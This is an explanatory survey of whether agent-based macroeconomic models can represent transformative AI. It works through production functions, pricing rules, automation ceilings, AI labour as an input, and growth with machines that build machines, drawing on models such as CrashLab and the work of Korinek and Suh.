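# Can agent-based macroeconomic models represent transformative AI?

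## Agent-based macroeconomic models and the demands of transformative AI

An agent-based macroeconomic model is a computer simulation of a whole economy, built from individual households, firms and banks. Each of these agents has its own record of what it owns, owes, earns and sells, and follows rules, such as raising its price after selling out. The agents trade with one another over many periods, and the model calculates output, unemployment and inflation by summing or averaging across them. Economists use such models to study financial crises, taxes, monetary policy and climate policy. Interest in them grew after the 2008 crisis, which the standard models of the time had failed to forecast.

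Most agent-based macroeconomic models describe an economy in which people do the work, new technology saves a little labour at a time, and wages pay for most of what households buy. Transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could remove all of these conditions. What the agents do in each period determines which parts of a model would then fail and which would still work.

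### One simulated quarter

*Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (Terry-Doyle and Barrett, 2025) presents a model small enough to follow from start to finish. It contains households, firms that make consumer goods, firms that make machines, and banks. Each period is one quarter of a year.

A consumer-goods firm begins by planning its output. It does not know future demand, so it estimates it as a weighted average of its past demand, with recent quarters counting most. Suppose a firm expected to sell 100 units last quarter but found buyers for only 92. If it moves its expectation halfway towards actual demand, it now plans for 96.

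The plan becomes a number of workers through the production function, the formula that turns inputs such as workers and machines into output. Terry-Doyle and Barrett use a very simple one:

output = the smaller of (a × N) and (K / ν)

Here N is the number of workers, a is what each worker produces, K is the firm's stock of machines, and ν is the amount of machinery that one unit of output requires. The scarcer input limits output, and adding more of the other does not raise it. If each worker in the invented firm makes two units, the firm needs 48 workers to produce its planned 96 units, two fewer than before. Firms that need staff post vacancies and raise their wage offers when they cannot fill the jobs, while unemployed households send out applications.

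Firms then produce, pay wages and reset their prices. They raise prices after excess demand and lower them when goods are left over, while also adjusting towards the average price. Next, each household tries to spend a fixed proportion of its income and savings. The propensity to consume is the fraction of an extra unit of income that a household spends on consumption. A household visits only a handful of firms, is more likely to find large ones, and buys from the cheapest it finds. One firm may therefore sell out while another, which no household visited, has unsold goods. The two workers whom the invented firm no longer needs have only their savings to spend, so the firms they bought from will plan to produce less next quarter.

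Consumer-goods firms also order machines from firms in the capital-goods sector. A firm that cannot cover its machines or wages with its own money applies for a bank loan. The bank lends more freely when its capital is high relative to its target, and each loan creates a new deposit in the borrower's account.

Terry-Doyle and Barrett deliberately left out the government, because well-chosen taxes and public spending would damp the financial cycles they wanted to study. Larger models include a government, which typically taxes wages and profits and pays unemployed workers a fraction of the going wage, while a central bank sets the interest rate. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), the government revises its welfare spending after the labour market closes and before firms produce.

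At the end of the quarter, a firm that has run out of deposits goes bankrupt, its workers lose their jobs, and its bank absorbs the unpaid loans. A bank with negative equity also fails, and its depositors bear the loss. New firms replace the bankrupt ones one for one before the next quarter begins.

The model is stock-flow consistent, meaning that every payment has a payer and a receiver and every financial asset is someone's liability. This matters for automation because if firms stop paying wages but keep selling goods, the modeller has to decide whose account holds the money that would have gone to workers.

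Because agents meet at random, a single run proves little. Modellers repeat the simulation with different random draws and compare the averages and spread of the results. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), an agent-based study, follows 2,000 households for 600 periods and repeats its experiments with ten to twelve sets of draws.

### How equilibrium models differ

Most mainstream macroeconomic models take the opposite approach to agent-based models. In the textbook version, the modeller replaces all households with one imagined household, called a representative agent, that plans over its whole future with a correct understanding of how the economy works. The modeller then solves for the prices and quantities at which all plans fit together and markets clear, meaning that buyers take everything sellers offer.

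Unsold goods and involuntary unemployment can appear in such a model only if the modeller adds a particular obstacle, such as wages that are slow to fall. With only one household, the model also cannot represent differences in wealth. This second objection is somewhat weaker now because newer equilibrium models contain many households that differ in wealth and in their luck in the labour market. These models can show how a policy affects rich and poor differently, which was once a selling point of agent-based work. They still mostly lack direct dealings between particular agents whose plans may not fit together.

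Every model of either kind needs a closure, the assumption that decides what adjusts to make total spending equal total output. In a market-clearing model, it is mainly prices that adjust. In Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model, a shortfall in demand leaves firms with unsold goods, and they respond by cutting prices and planning for less demand. Wossnig's closure is closer to the equilibrium tradition, because output always equals what the economy can produce and investment absorbs whatever is not consumed. Readers therefore can't infer much about how demand behaves from the label "agent-based", since a model can have thousands of distinct households and still rule out a slump by assumption.

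### The main families

The Keynes-plus-Schumpeter family, which Giovanni Dosi, Giorgio Fagiolo and Andrea Roventini introduced in 2010, combines Joseph Schumpeter's account of innovation with John Maynard Keynes's account of demand. Machine makers search for better machines, while wages and public spending determine how much firms can sell. Eurace began as a European research project and continues in two branches. The Bielefeld branch models workers' skills and regional labour markets, while the Genoa branch models banking and credit in more detail.

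A third family of models is built around accounting. In *Agent Based-Stock Flow Consistent Macroeconomics*, Caiani, Godin and colleagues (2016) offered a benchmark model, with rules and tools for building, calibrating and checking similar models. They tested it mainly against stylised facts, the broad regularities in past data that economists expect a model to reproduce. Both Terry-Doyle and Barrett and Wossnig draw on this benchmark.

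Models of the fourth family start from a real country's national accounts. *An agent-based modeling approach for real-world economic systems* (2022) presents one that reproduces Spain's social accounting matrix, a table of who pays whom in an economy. Because the model is meant to show how an economy functions in the short run, it leaves out additions to capital goods and the effects of new technologies and skills. Those omissions are sensible when analyzing next year's budget, but they mean that the models most closely tied to data can be the least informative about technical change.

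### Transformative AI as three demands

The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers tended to picture something too small. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. Economists have since proposed a growth threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) proposes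 productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average.

Definitions based on the size of AI's effects are of little help in building a model. Karnofsky's more detailed definition helps more because it describes what the AI does. One route to transformation is AI that can perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Another is AI that can do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some technology that then transforms the world. Three separate demands on a model can be drawn from descriptions like these and from later work by economists.

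**Near-total automation** means that the automation share, the fraction of production tasks done by machines or AI, approaches one. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, points out that labour is now the bottleneck in production, most people's main source of income, and the main use of time for working-age adults. Near-total automation threatens all three roles at once. He and Donghyun Suh compared scenarios over twenty simulated years. With business as usual, output grew steadily and wages rose. With transformative AI, output grew more than tenfold and wages eventually collapsed. Pascual Restrepo derives a related result, that the labour share, the fraction of national income paid as wages, can vanish even if some people still work. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise his chapter in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens a 2025 conference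 volume.

How output responds to the last few human tasks depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is below one, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can add, so the few tasks that still need people can limit output even when machines are abundant. Wossnig sets the elasticity at 0.6 between workers and the machines or AI that work alongside them.

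**AI systems as economic actors.** AI may run firms or make purchases itself, as well as being a tool that human managers buy. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in another chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, describe autonomous AI agents that process information at superhuman speed, coordinate perfectly and may get round regulations designed with human psychology in mind. A shopper who visits a few stores and takes the cheapest offer is a reasonable model of a person, but a poor one of software that can compare every seller at once. The goods in most models exist to satisfy people, so a modeller would also have to decide what an AI buyer wants.

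**Very fast growth in capability.** Korinek reports that the computing power (compute) used to train leading AI systems grew about fourfold a year over the fifteen years to 2024. Better algorithms multiplied that by roughly two and a half, so effective compute grew tenfold a year. Spread evenly, this is a rise of nearly 80 per cent in each simulated quarter, while average labour productivity in Terry-Doyle and Barrett's growth scenario rises by about half of one per cent. A tenfold increase in effective compute does not bring a tenfold increase in output, but the gap shows how far the economy could move while a firm is still averaging its past sales.

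Growth could be even faster if better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. But Benjamin Jones argues in the same conference volume that physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace of human adoption would hold innovation back no matter how abundant machine intelligence became. A model needs to include both this feedback loop and these obstacles to represent the speed of growth.

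The three demands need not occur together. AI might automate nearly all work over a century while people still own every firm and do all the shopping, or it might accelerate science within a decade while most jobs remain. A model could represent the first case well and be useless for the second, so a single verdict on whether it can represent transformative AI would not be very useful.

### What it means to represent a transformation

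"Represent" can also mean several things, the least demanding being that the model still runs at the extreme. Engineers and economists check this with a limit test, in which they set an input to an extreme value, such as zero workers, and see whether the output remains sensible. A crash is easier to notice than a wrong result. In *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (2015), labour is the only input and each worker makes one unit, so production equals the size of the workforce. With zero workers, production can still be calculated, but it is zero. That describes a general strike, whereas under full automation production would continue without workers.

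A model that contains the mechanism leading to extreme automation does more than one that can only run with automation set at that level. Wossnig's model can run with AI performing about 99 per cent of cognitive tasks and robots about 95 per cent of routine ones, but the modeller set the paths to those figures in advance. The robots' share starts to rise in period 60 and AI's in period 110, and nothing that happens in the simulated economy, such as a wage rise or a collapse in profits, can hasten or delay either. This is a fair simplification for studying which taxes reach the income from automation once it has happened, as Wossnig does, but not for studying whether automation will happen or how fast.

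Discipline by evidence goes beyond both. It requires observations to narrow down the rules and numbers enough that the results could have come out differently and been found wrong. The evidence can be strong for one part of a model and weak for another. Wossnig takes the spread of returns on household wealth from measured data, and the untaxed economy then settles at a concentration of wealth close to that of rich countries, with about 24 per cent held by the top one per cent. The evidence is weaker for the share of the value produced in cognitive work that goes to the owners of the AI technology. Wossnig sets this share at a quarter, guided by studies of how far American firms price above their costs, but economists dispute the size of those markups, and Wossnig calls the value illustrative. The results therefore compare policies under the model's assumptions and do not forecast inequality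 in any year. In the simulation, a wealth tax lowers inequality far more than an income tax that funds a universal basic income.

### The case for the method, and where its limits lie

Agent-based modelling is worth trying on this subject mostly because it does not require markets to clear, and they may well not clear in an economy where AI is displacing workers en masse. Wages are a cost to the firm that pays them and revenue to the firms where workers shop, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI saves its whole wage bill but loses few of its own sales. If all firms do this at once, and their owners neither spend nor invest the extra profit, each firm is left with unsold goods, plans for lower sales, and cuts again. Nobody wants this outcome, but no single firm can prevent it. An agent-based model can generate this coordination failure from individual decisions, or show it fading when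 owners do spend. A model that assumes all goods are sold cannot help determine which would happen.

Agent-based models also do not need identical agents. When most income comes from machines, its distribution depends mainly on who owns them, and a simulation can record every household's holdings. Modelers can also add new types of agent, such as a firm with no employees or a purchasing program that holds deposits and buys compute but no food. Adding such an agent to a simulation means writing another set of rules, while adding one to an equilibrium model may make the equations impossible to solve.

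Terry-Doyle and Barrett make a bolder claim, that agent-based models can simulate a change of regime without historical data. Their study is a fair test, because no modern economy has gone long without growth. They lowered average productivity growth from two per cent a year to zero. Unemployment fell and output became less volatile, but crises grew more frequent and more severe, and market concentration rose. A model of aggregates alone could not have shown the changes among individual firms. The study supports the claim that such a simulation can be run without historical data, but not that its results can be trusted. Firms and households in the zero-growth runs follow the same rules as before, which is easier to accept for a slowdown of two percentage points than for an economy without wages.

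Many of the obstacles are specific to particular models, and rewriting those models would remove them. The capital-goods firms in Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model make machines with labour alone, so an economy without workers could not make new machines. Wossnig's model has 2,000 different households but a single aggregate firm sector, so it cannot represent competition between automated and unautomated firms. The Spanish model has no new technology. These choices suited other purposes, and a model with a different production function or a second kind of firm would still be agent-based.

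Other limits would remain even if the models were rewritten. An agent-based model can show what follows from a set of rules, but not that the rules are true. For human households and firms, modellers can draw on surveys, experiments and company records, though critics still complain that the models have too many adjustable parameters and that testing them amounts to matching stylised facts. No comparable record exists for a firm run by AI in an economy of other such firms. Two modellers could therefore write different and equally defensible rules for the same AI buyer and get opposite results, which makes the freedom to add any agent a weakness too.

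## Production and prices when firms need few or no workers

In most agent-based models, a firm's production function and pricing rule both depend on its number of workers, so near-total automation causes problems in these parts first. CrashLab is a clear example because the think tank New Consensus built it specifically to study job losses from AI. This open-source simulator lets users try out policies such as a basic income or a job guarantee. At full scale, it simulates a million households, 50,000 firms, three banks and a government in monthly steps.

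### CrashLab's production and pricing rules

New Consensus' *Methodology* gives each firm this production function:

output = the smaller of (A × L) and (K / κ)

This is Terry-Doyle and Barrett's formula in different letters, with L for the number of employees, A for what each of them produces and κ for the machinery needed per unit of output. If L is zero, output is zero, however many machines the firm owns. AI can enter the formula only as an increase in A, so the number of workers a firm needs can approach zero but never reach it.

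CrashLab firms can't get very close to needing no workers either, because New Consensus caps A at ten times its starting value "to prevent runaway growth". At the cap, a firm making its original output still needs a tenth of its original staff. A normally grows by 0.05 per cent a month and would take about 384 years to reach the cap, so the cap matters only in simulations where technology improves much faster, which are the kind CrashLab is meant to run.

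The pricing rule breaks down before the production function does. A firm aims for this price:

target price = (w / A) × (1 + markup)

The wage is w, so w / A is the labour cost of one unit. The price formula leaves out the cost of machines. This matters little while wages are the main expense, because the markup can cover that cost. Suppose a worker earns 3,000 a month and makes 100 units. Labour then costs 30 per unit, and a markup of 20 per cent gives a price of 36. If wear and interest on the machines come to 4 per unit, the firm keeps 2 per unit.

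If A rises tenfold and the wage stays the same, labour costs 3 per unit and the target price drops to 3.60. Machines still cost 4 per unit because κ has not changed, so the firm loses 3.40 on each unit it sells at that price. CrashLab firms raise their markups when stocks run low, which would reduce the losses, but only after shortages had appeared. A firm that loses money for twelve months in a row and can't pay its wages goes bankrupt. A user could therefore see thousands of firms go bankrupt and attribute it to automation, when the cause was a price that left out the cost of machines, their largest expense.

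New Consensus' *Three Futures* describes the scenario that CrashLab is meant to explore. AI permanently replaces 25 per cent of all workers over five years (2 per cent in the first year, then 4, 5, 6 and 8). As in Wossnig's model, the timetable is fixed in advance. By year ten, unemployment is 40 to 50 per cent and GDP has halved. These outcomes did not come from a simulation. New Consensus marked them as placeholders until the million-household simulation could supply exact figures, and had not replaced them as of December 2026.

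New Consensus' *Simulate the Crash Before It Happens*, a plain-language guide, states its conclusions much more confidently. It describes collapse without social intervention as "mathematically inevitable" and reports that no settings of the simulator avoid it. The published equations are a poor basis for such a claim about AI. The guide predicts that AI will staff new companies, yet a firm in CrashLab produces nothing without human staff. Even the 25 per cent scenario is ambiguous. Removing a quarter of the workers without changing A cuts what the workforce can make by a quarter, as an epidemic might. To represent replacement by AI, the modeller must also raise A by a third, so that the remaining workers can make the original output. The slump would then begin with a shortage of customers rather than goods.

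The placeholder figures are also hard to reconcile with CrashLab's rules for government. Once unemployment passes 10 per cent, the government starts hiring unemployed people and can employ up to 30 per cent of the workforce. If that rule is switched on and the government hires as many people as it allows, unemployment of 40 to 50 per cent would leave private firms employing only 20 to 30 per cent of the workforce.

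### The ceiling set by the remaining human tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Wossnig uses a standard formula of this kind:

Y = A × [ (1 − I)^(1/e) × L^((e−1)/e) + I^(1/e) × K^((e−1)/e) ]^(e/(e−1))

Y is output, I is the automation share, and e is the elasticity of substitution. L and K are effective labour and effective machinery, meaning the amount of each multiplied by its productivity. The factor A now raises the productivity of everything, not only of workers.

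When e is below one, this formula has a ceiling that no number of machines can lift. At Wossnig's value of 0.6, the exponent (e−1)/e is minus two-thirds. As K grows without limit, K raised to that power shrinks to zero, and the whole machine term drops out. The two exponents on the labour term then partly cancel:

highest possible Y = A × (1 − I)^(1/(e−1)) × L

The table shows how output per unit of effective labour approaches this ceiling when e = 0.6 and A = 1. One unit of machinery does as much as one worker in any task that machines can do.

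| Share of tasks automated | 10 units of machinery per worker | 1,000 units per worker | Unlimited machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 10.8 | 496 | 1,789 |
| 99% | 10.2 | 957 | 100,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The last few tasks matter so much because automating any one of them lets its workers move to the rest. Going from 95 to 99 per cent automation cuts the number of human tasks to a fifth and raises the ceiling 56-fold, and going to 100 per cent removes the ceiling. An economy with 99 per cent automation therefore does not closely approximate a fully automated one when machines are plentiful, though the difference hardly matters when they are scarce, as the column for 10 units shows.

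*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives the same expression for the ceiling as the highest wage that a given level of automation allows. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.) As the number of machines grows without limit, each additional one adds almost nothing to output, and nearly all output goes to the people doing the last human tasks. Once machines can do those tasks too, a worker earns only what an equivalent machine earns. A small error in the share of tasks eventually automated could therefore change a forecast of very high wages into one of very low wages.

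The elasticity has an equally large effect. At 99 per cent automation, the ceiling is 100 if inputs can't replace each other at all, 10,000 if e is 0.5, 100,000 if e is 0.6, and 10^20 if e is 0.9. Economists estimate elasticities from economies in which people still do a large share of the work, so a modeller can't use those estimates to choose among these ceilings.

In the column for 10 units, output falls as automation goes from 95 to 100 per cent, because the formula spreads the machinery over ever more tasks while the workers crowd into the few that are left. A sensible firm would move some workers back to tasks that machines can also do. Korinek and Suh allow this, and in their version output stays at 11 once automation passes 91 per cent. If a modeller raises I on a fixed timetable without giving firms that option, automation can make the modelled economy poorer purely because of how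 the formula assigns work.

### Whether people keep finding new tasks

Because so much depends on the last human tasks, a model needs to explain how many there will be. Neves, Campos and Silva (2019), in *Innovation and Employment*, built an agent-based model in which 100 firms change that number themselves. Each unit of output requires ten tasks, and a firm chooses the ten most valuable it knows. A firm whose product is worth less than a threshold tries to discover a better task. Other firms try to automate a task if they have any left that robots could do. People always do new tasks at first.

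This model passes half of a limit test. Employees can finish a certain number of complete sets of manual tasks, robots can finish a certain number of sets of automated tasks, and output is the smaller number. If a firm has no manual tasks, Neves and colleagues treat the limit from employees as infinite, so production continues without workers. Their pay formula fails:

expected productivity per employee = (value of a unit of output − automated tasks × cost of a robot) / manual tasks

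A robot costs 0.25 per period in interest and depreciation. For a product worth 10, an employee's expected productivity is 1.75 when five of the ten tasks are manual and 7.75 when only one is. The formula for expected productivity divides by zero when no tasks are manual.

The simulations never reached the point where firms need few or no workers. Neves and colleagues took the share of tasks that robots could ever do from a 2017 McKinsey report (about 46 per cent on average) and held it fixed. Employment settled at around 60 per cent when roughly a quarter of firms were looking for new tasks, and around 75 per cent when three-quarters were. These figures are now of historical interest. The fixed limit guaranteed that people would keep more than half of all tasks, and the rule that new tasks start out manual added further jobs. Neves and colleagues list that rule among the model's limitations.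 A later model, in *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Roventini and Virgillito, 2022), also includes both job-destroying and job-creating innovation, but which effect is larger depends on how the labour market sets wages.

Korinek and Suh give a good reason to doubt that new tasks would at first need human workers. They break work down into elementary tasks, which are much smaller than those in a job description, and argue that new occupations mostly recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what output is wanted, writing an instruction, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI. If AI can perform every elementary task, it can do a new job as soon as the job exists.

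Wages then depend on how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and machines can do everything below a threshold that rises over time. If there is a most complex human task, the threshold eventually reaches it and wages collapse, no matter how much households save. If there is no upper limit, some work always remains for people, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of machines. Automation lowers wages by leaving workers to compete for fewer tasks, while the accumulation of machines raises them by making human work scarce again.

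With their parameter values, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year in the business-as-usual scenario, and wages grow by about 2 per cent a year. Faster automation at first raises wages more quickly, and long-run wage growth peaks when the human share shrinks by 9 per cent a year. Above 18 per cent a year, capital accumulation can't keep up with automation, and wages end up equal to what equivalent machinery earns.

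Wages can also collapse well before automation is complete. They do so when machinery per worker falls to I / (1 − I), where I is the automated share of tasks. This threshold is 9 units at 90 per cent automation and 99 units at 99 per cent. In a scenario where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, which combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that stay human, wages also collapse but begin to recover around year nine, when enough machines have accumulated.

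The case for an upper limit on task complexity seems strong, since human brains have finite computing capacity. The better reason to expect some human work to last is that people may want humans to do it. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers as roles that society might reserve for humans even if machines could fill them. An agent-based modeller should put such jobs into households' preferences or the law rather than the production function, so that a simulation can show what happens to wages if customers change their minds or firms move abroad.

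Agent-based models could also represent unemployment, which Korinek and Suh leave out. Their single household always supplies all its labour at whatever wage clears the market, so a fall in the value of work lowers wages but not employment. Where wages are slow to fall, or unemployment benefits set a floor under them, the same technology would cause mass unemployment instead.

### Letting firms buy AI labour

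The smallest useful repair to CrashLab would be to add AI labour to human labour:

output = the smaller of (A × (workers + AI labour)) and (K / κ)

A firm with no employees could then produce as long as it had the machines and bought enough AI labour. Several recent economic models include a similar choice between AI and workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm decides what fraction of its tasks to automate, from none to all. For each task, it pays either a price for AI or a wage for a person, and the AI price is never higher than the wage.

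*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) likewise lets a firm's human share run from zero to one, and it derives how wages would relate to the rental price of AI labour. If all-human and all-AI firms both operate at their best size and break even, the ratio of the wage to the AI rental price must equal the ratio of output per worker in the all-human firm to output per AI unit in the all-AI firm. A worker who produces twice as much as an AI unit would therefore earn twice its rental price. CrashLab firms adjust wages according to staff turnover and the number of applicants. If they could hire AI labour, they would also need to compare wages with its price.

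Adding the two kinds of labour together makes them perfect substitutes. If all firms were identical, they would replace their entire staff in the month AI became cheaper, which isn't plausible. One remedy is to let firms differ in how well they use AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) starts with firms that use inputs in fixed proportions, as CrashLab firms do, and that differ only in how effectively they deploy the same AI. Together, these firms behave like a single production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, the same type as the task formula above. An agent-based modeller can therefore keep fixed proportions within each firm and let substitution come from the differences between firms. However, the paper's two inputs are people who manage AI and people who do tasks by hand, so its economy would produce nothing without workers.

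Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, go further and make artificial labour a third input alongside human labour and physical capital. It does tasks as a worker would, but its owners can build more of it and collect the income. They combine the two kinds of labour as follows:

labour services = [ (1 − β) × a^θ × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

L is human labour, Λ is artificial labour, β is the automation share, and a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they keep. Because ρ is between zero and one, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour is above one. Labour services are therefore still positive when L is zero, and they have no ceiling even when β is below one. This formula passes the limit test only because it assumes that plentiful AI can make up for missing people in the tasks people still do. The task formula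 with e = 0.6 assumes the opposite, and a modeller needs evidence to choose between the two formulas.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses an agent-based model to simulate a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for jobs, win them and lose them. A firm dismisses a person if an adequate AI is available and the savings over twelve periods exceed the cost of firing. When AI cost 70 per cent of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost the same as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, even though firms dismissed nobody.

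This happened because cheap AI made it profitable for firms to expand. They had 312 positions when AI was cheap and 277 when it was expensive, and people filled some of the extra ones. Expensive AI still filled many of the existing openings, because AI applicants could apply to every round of vacancies while people had to search. The result hardly changed when Fofanah cut AI applications from five per period to one. It depended much more on how strongly customers responded to lower prices. Unemployment rose by 7.2 points when they responded weakly and by 0.3 points when they responded strongly.

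Fofanah describes the simulation as a way to show a mechanism, not to measure real markets, and two assumptions limit where the mechanism applies. First, wages and each firm's demand curve are fixed, so job losses don't reduce demand. Second, Fofanah treats buying AI software as the same event as hiring an AI worker. The result at equal prices depends on AI filling a vacancy that a person could have filled, but a company that buys a software licence can usually still hire someone for the job. AI did about a third of the work by the end of the simulation, so the results provide little evidence about an economy where it does nearly all of it.

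### Prices that include machines and compute

Once firms can buy AI labour, their prices have to cover it. A simple correction adds up everything the firm spends on production:

price = (1 + markup) × (wages + machine costs + AI and compute costs) / output

In the earlier example, labour cost 3 per unit and machines cost 4. If AI adds 1, the unit cost is 8 and a 20 per cent markup gives a price of 9.60. If the firm then replaces its last workers by spending 2 per unit on AI instead of 1, its unit cost falls to 6 and its price to 7.20. The price still falls as automation advances, but it no longer approaches zero.

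For firms that follow the task formula, Korinek and Suh derive the matching cost:

unit cost = (1 / A) × [ I × R^(1−e) + (1 − I) × w^(1−e) ]^(1/(1−e))

R is the cost of using one unit of machinery for one period. When I reaches one, the wage drops out of the unit cost, which becomes R / A. Applying the markup to the unit cost keeps prices consistent with production up to and including full automation. The formula holds while workers cost more than equivalent machinery. If wages fall below that point, firms also use people for automated tasks.

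CrashLab's staffing rule would need a similar change. Firms currently divide expected demand by A to decide how many people to employ. They would instead need to plan how much human labour, AI labour and machinery to buy, based on their relative costs. Software complicates this plan because much of its cost is in development and making another copy costs very little. A firm that spreads its development costs over more sales has a lower unit cost, so its price depends on its own sales forecast. CrashLab firms don't have this problem because wages are their only cost.

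### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

Adding AI labour as a separate input still leaves the modeller to decide whether a given AI system is a worker or a machine. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, avoid the question by dividing inputs differently. Hardware performs physical actions and includes human muscle, machines and computers. Software supplies the instructions and includes both human thought and computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each group, but production always needs both groups:

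output = F( ζN + K , A × (hN + ψχK) )

The first term in F is hardware, and the second is software. N is the number of people, ζ is the physical work each can do, and h is their average skill. K is physical capital, χ is the share of K that is compute, and ψ measures how well programs can do the tasks that existing knowledge covers. A is technological knowledge, which both people and programs use.

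Growiec and colleagues obtain the usual formula with capital and labour as a special case by assuming that machines do all the physical work (ζ = 0) and people do all the thinking (χ = 0). CrashLab's production function is the strictest version of that case, with no substitution between machines and people. On this interpretation, its output falls to zero without workers because nobody is left to supply instructions. If χ is above zero, computers supply them and production continues.

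The division also helps represent partial automation. AI might take over most office work years before robots can replace electricians or care workers. In this framework, programs can supply nearly all the software while people still provide much of the hardware. A model with one kind of labour can't represent that economy, because its workers would either all keep their jobs or all lose them, regardless of what work they do.

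The new categories do not settle whether the last human tasks limit output. In the basic version, programs can fully replace human thinking, and Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes essential cognitive tasks that only people can do. In their example, a computer can perform one step of a task but the other step requires a person, so people and programs are complements in the task as a whole and the human step becomes a bottleneck. They use a version that allows for such limits to analyze American data.

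In those data, digital software grew by 4.8 per cent a year between 1968 and 2019, compared with 2.8 per cent for both physical capital and human cognitive work and 0.8 per cent for physical labour. A modeller could use the series to set a simulation's starting point, but only roughly. Growiec and colleagues divided equipment into hardware and software by assuming that people in more manual jobs use equipment with less software. They call this assumption tentative and say they lack the data to check it.

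With no people, the equation becomes F(K, AψχK). Programs are easy to copy, so they can run on all the available compute. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect hardware, particularly compute, to become the main limit on output. A firm in such an economy could produce as much as its machines and chips allow, so its growth would depend on how quickly other firms could build more of them.

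## Machines that build machines and the inputs that stay scarce

Agent-based models with a capital-goods sector usually have people building the machines, as in Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model. Suppose the sector employs 100 people who each make one machine a year, and 5 per cent of machines wear out annually. The stock can't grow beyond 2,000, because at that size the year's 100 new machines only replace the 100 that wear out. If consumer-goods firms automated all their work and 900 of their former employees began building machines, the limit would rise to 20,000. Once the stock reached that limit, it could grow only as fast as the workforce or its productivity.

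Wossnig removes this limit by not modelling how machines are made. Whatever output households and the government don't use becomes new capital, which the model divides between robots and AI hardware according to which earns more. A foreign owner nominally makes the robots and chips, but the model has no factories in either country, so orders are never delayed. As a result, growth no longer depends on people building machines, or on chip plants, copper or electricity.

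An agent-based model of machines that build machines would need capital-goods firms that use machines and AI labour as inputs and buy both from one another. Even a very simple economy of this kind behaves quite differently from one in which human workers build the machines.

### Growth without workers

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, sets out the arithmetic in a technical note on catch-up growth. Under full automation with no other scarce input, output is proportional to the stock of machines:

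output = q × K

Here K is the stock of machines and q is what one unit of machinery produces in a year. The economy invests a share s of its output, which adds s × q × K to the stock, while a fraction δ of existing machines wears out. Dividing the net change by K gives the growth rate:

growth = s × q − δ

The growth rate does not depend on the number of workers. If q is one third, three dollars of machinery produce one dollar of output a year, which is close to the ratio at the start of Wossnig's simulations. With an investment share of 0.6 and depreciation of 5 per cent, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year and doubles in about five years. Wossnig uses a depreciation rate of 5 per cent for robots but 18 per cent for AI hardware. At 18 per cent, growth falls to 2 per cent and doubling takes 35 years. An even split of capital between robots and AI hardware would give growth of 8.5 per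 cent.

Because so much depends on depreciation, a modeller has to be clear about what it measures. Wossnig's 18 per cent combines chips that become outdated in two to three years with data-centre buildings that last fifteen to thirty. But a chip that loses half its market price because a better one has come out can still do as many calculations as before. The gap between market value and capacity is even wider for trained AI models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that a leading model's share of revenue fell by 96 per cent in its first year, as competitors released better ones. Putting 96 per cent into the growth formula would make the modelled economy collapse even though every old AI model still worked. An agent-based model can avoid this by recording each asset's capacity separately from its market value. A new chip would then hurt the owners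 of old chips, and perhaps their banks, without reducing what the economy can produce.

Estimates of q differ too. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output data, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with no other technical progress. Once production is concentrated in the industries that matter most for making more machines, the economy doubles in about a year, or about two years with moderate saving. Doubling in one year, with all output reinvested and 5 per cent depreciation, would require each dollar of machinery to produce roughly 75 cents to a dollar annually, depending on how soon new machines start work. That is more than twice the figure in the example above, probably because an ordinary economy's capital includes many houses, roads and offices that robot factories would not need to copy. *Preparing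 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots could double in months even if the earnings of existing robots paid for all the new ones, provided factory construction did not cause delays.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not. The first result depends on q, the output per unit of capital, staying roughly constant as machines multiply. In Wossnig's model q falls, because the remaining human tasks limit what extra machines can add. The economy starts with capital worth 2.9 years of output and ends with 8 to 10 years' worth. At that point, investing 60 per cent of output with 5 per cent depreciation would give growth of only 1 to 2.5 per cent. Adding robot factories to such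 a model would therefore do little to raise growth unless the modeller also changed the production function.

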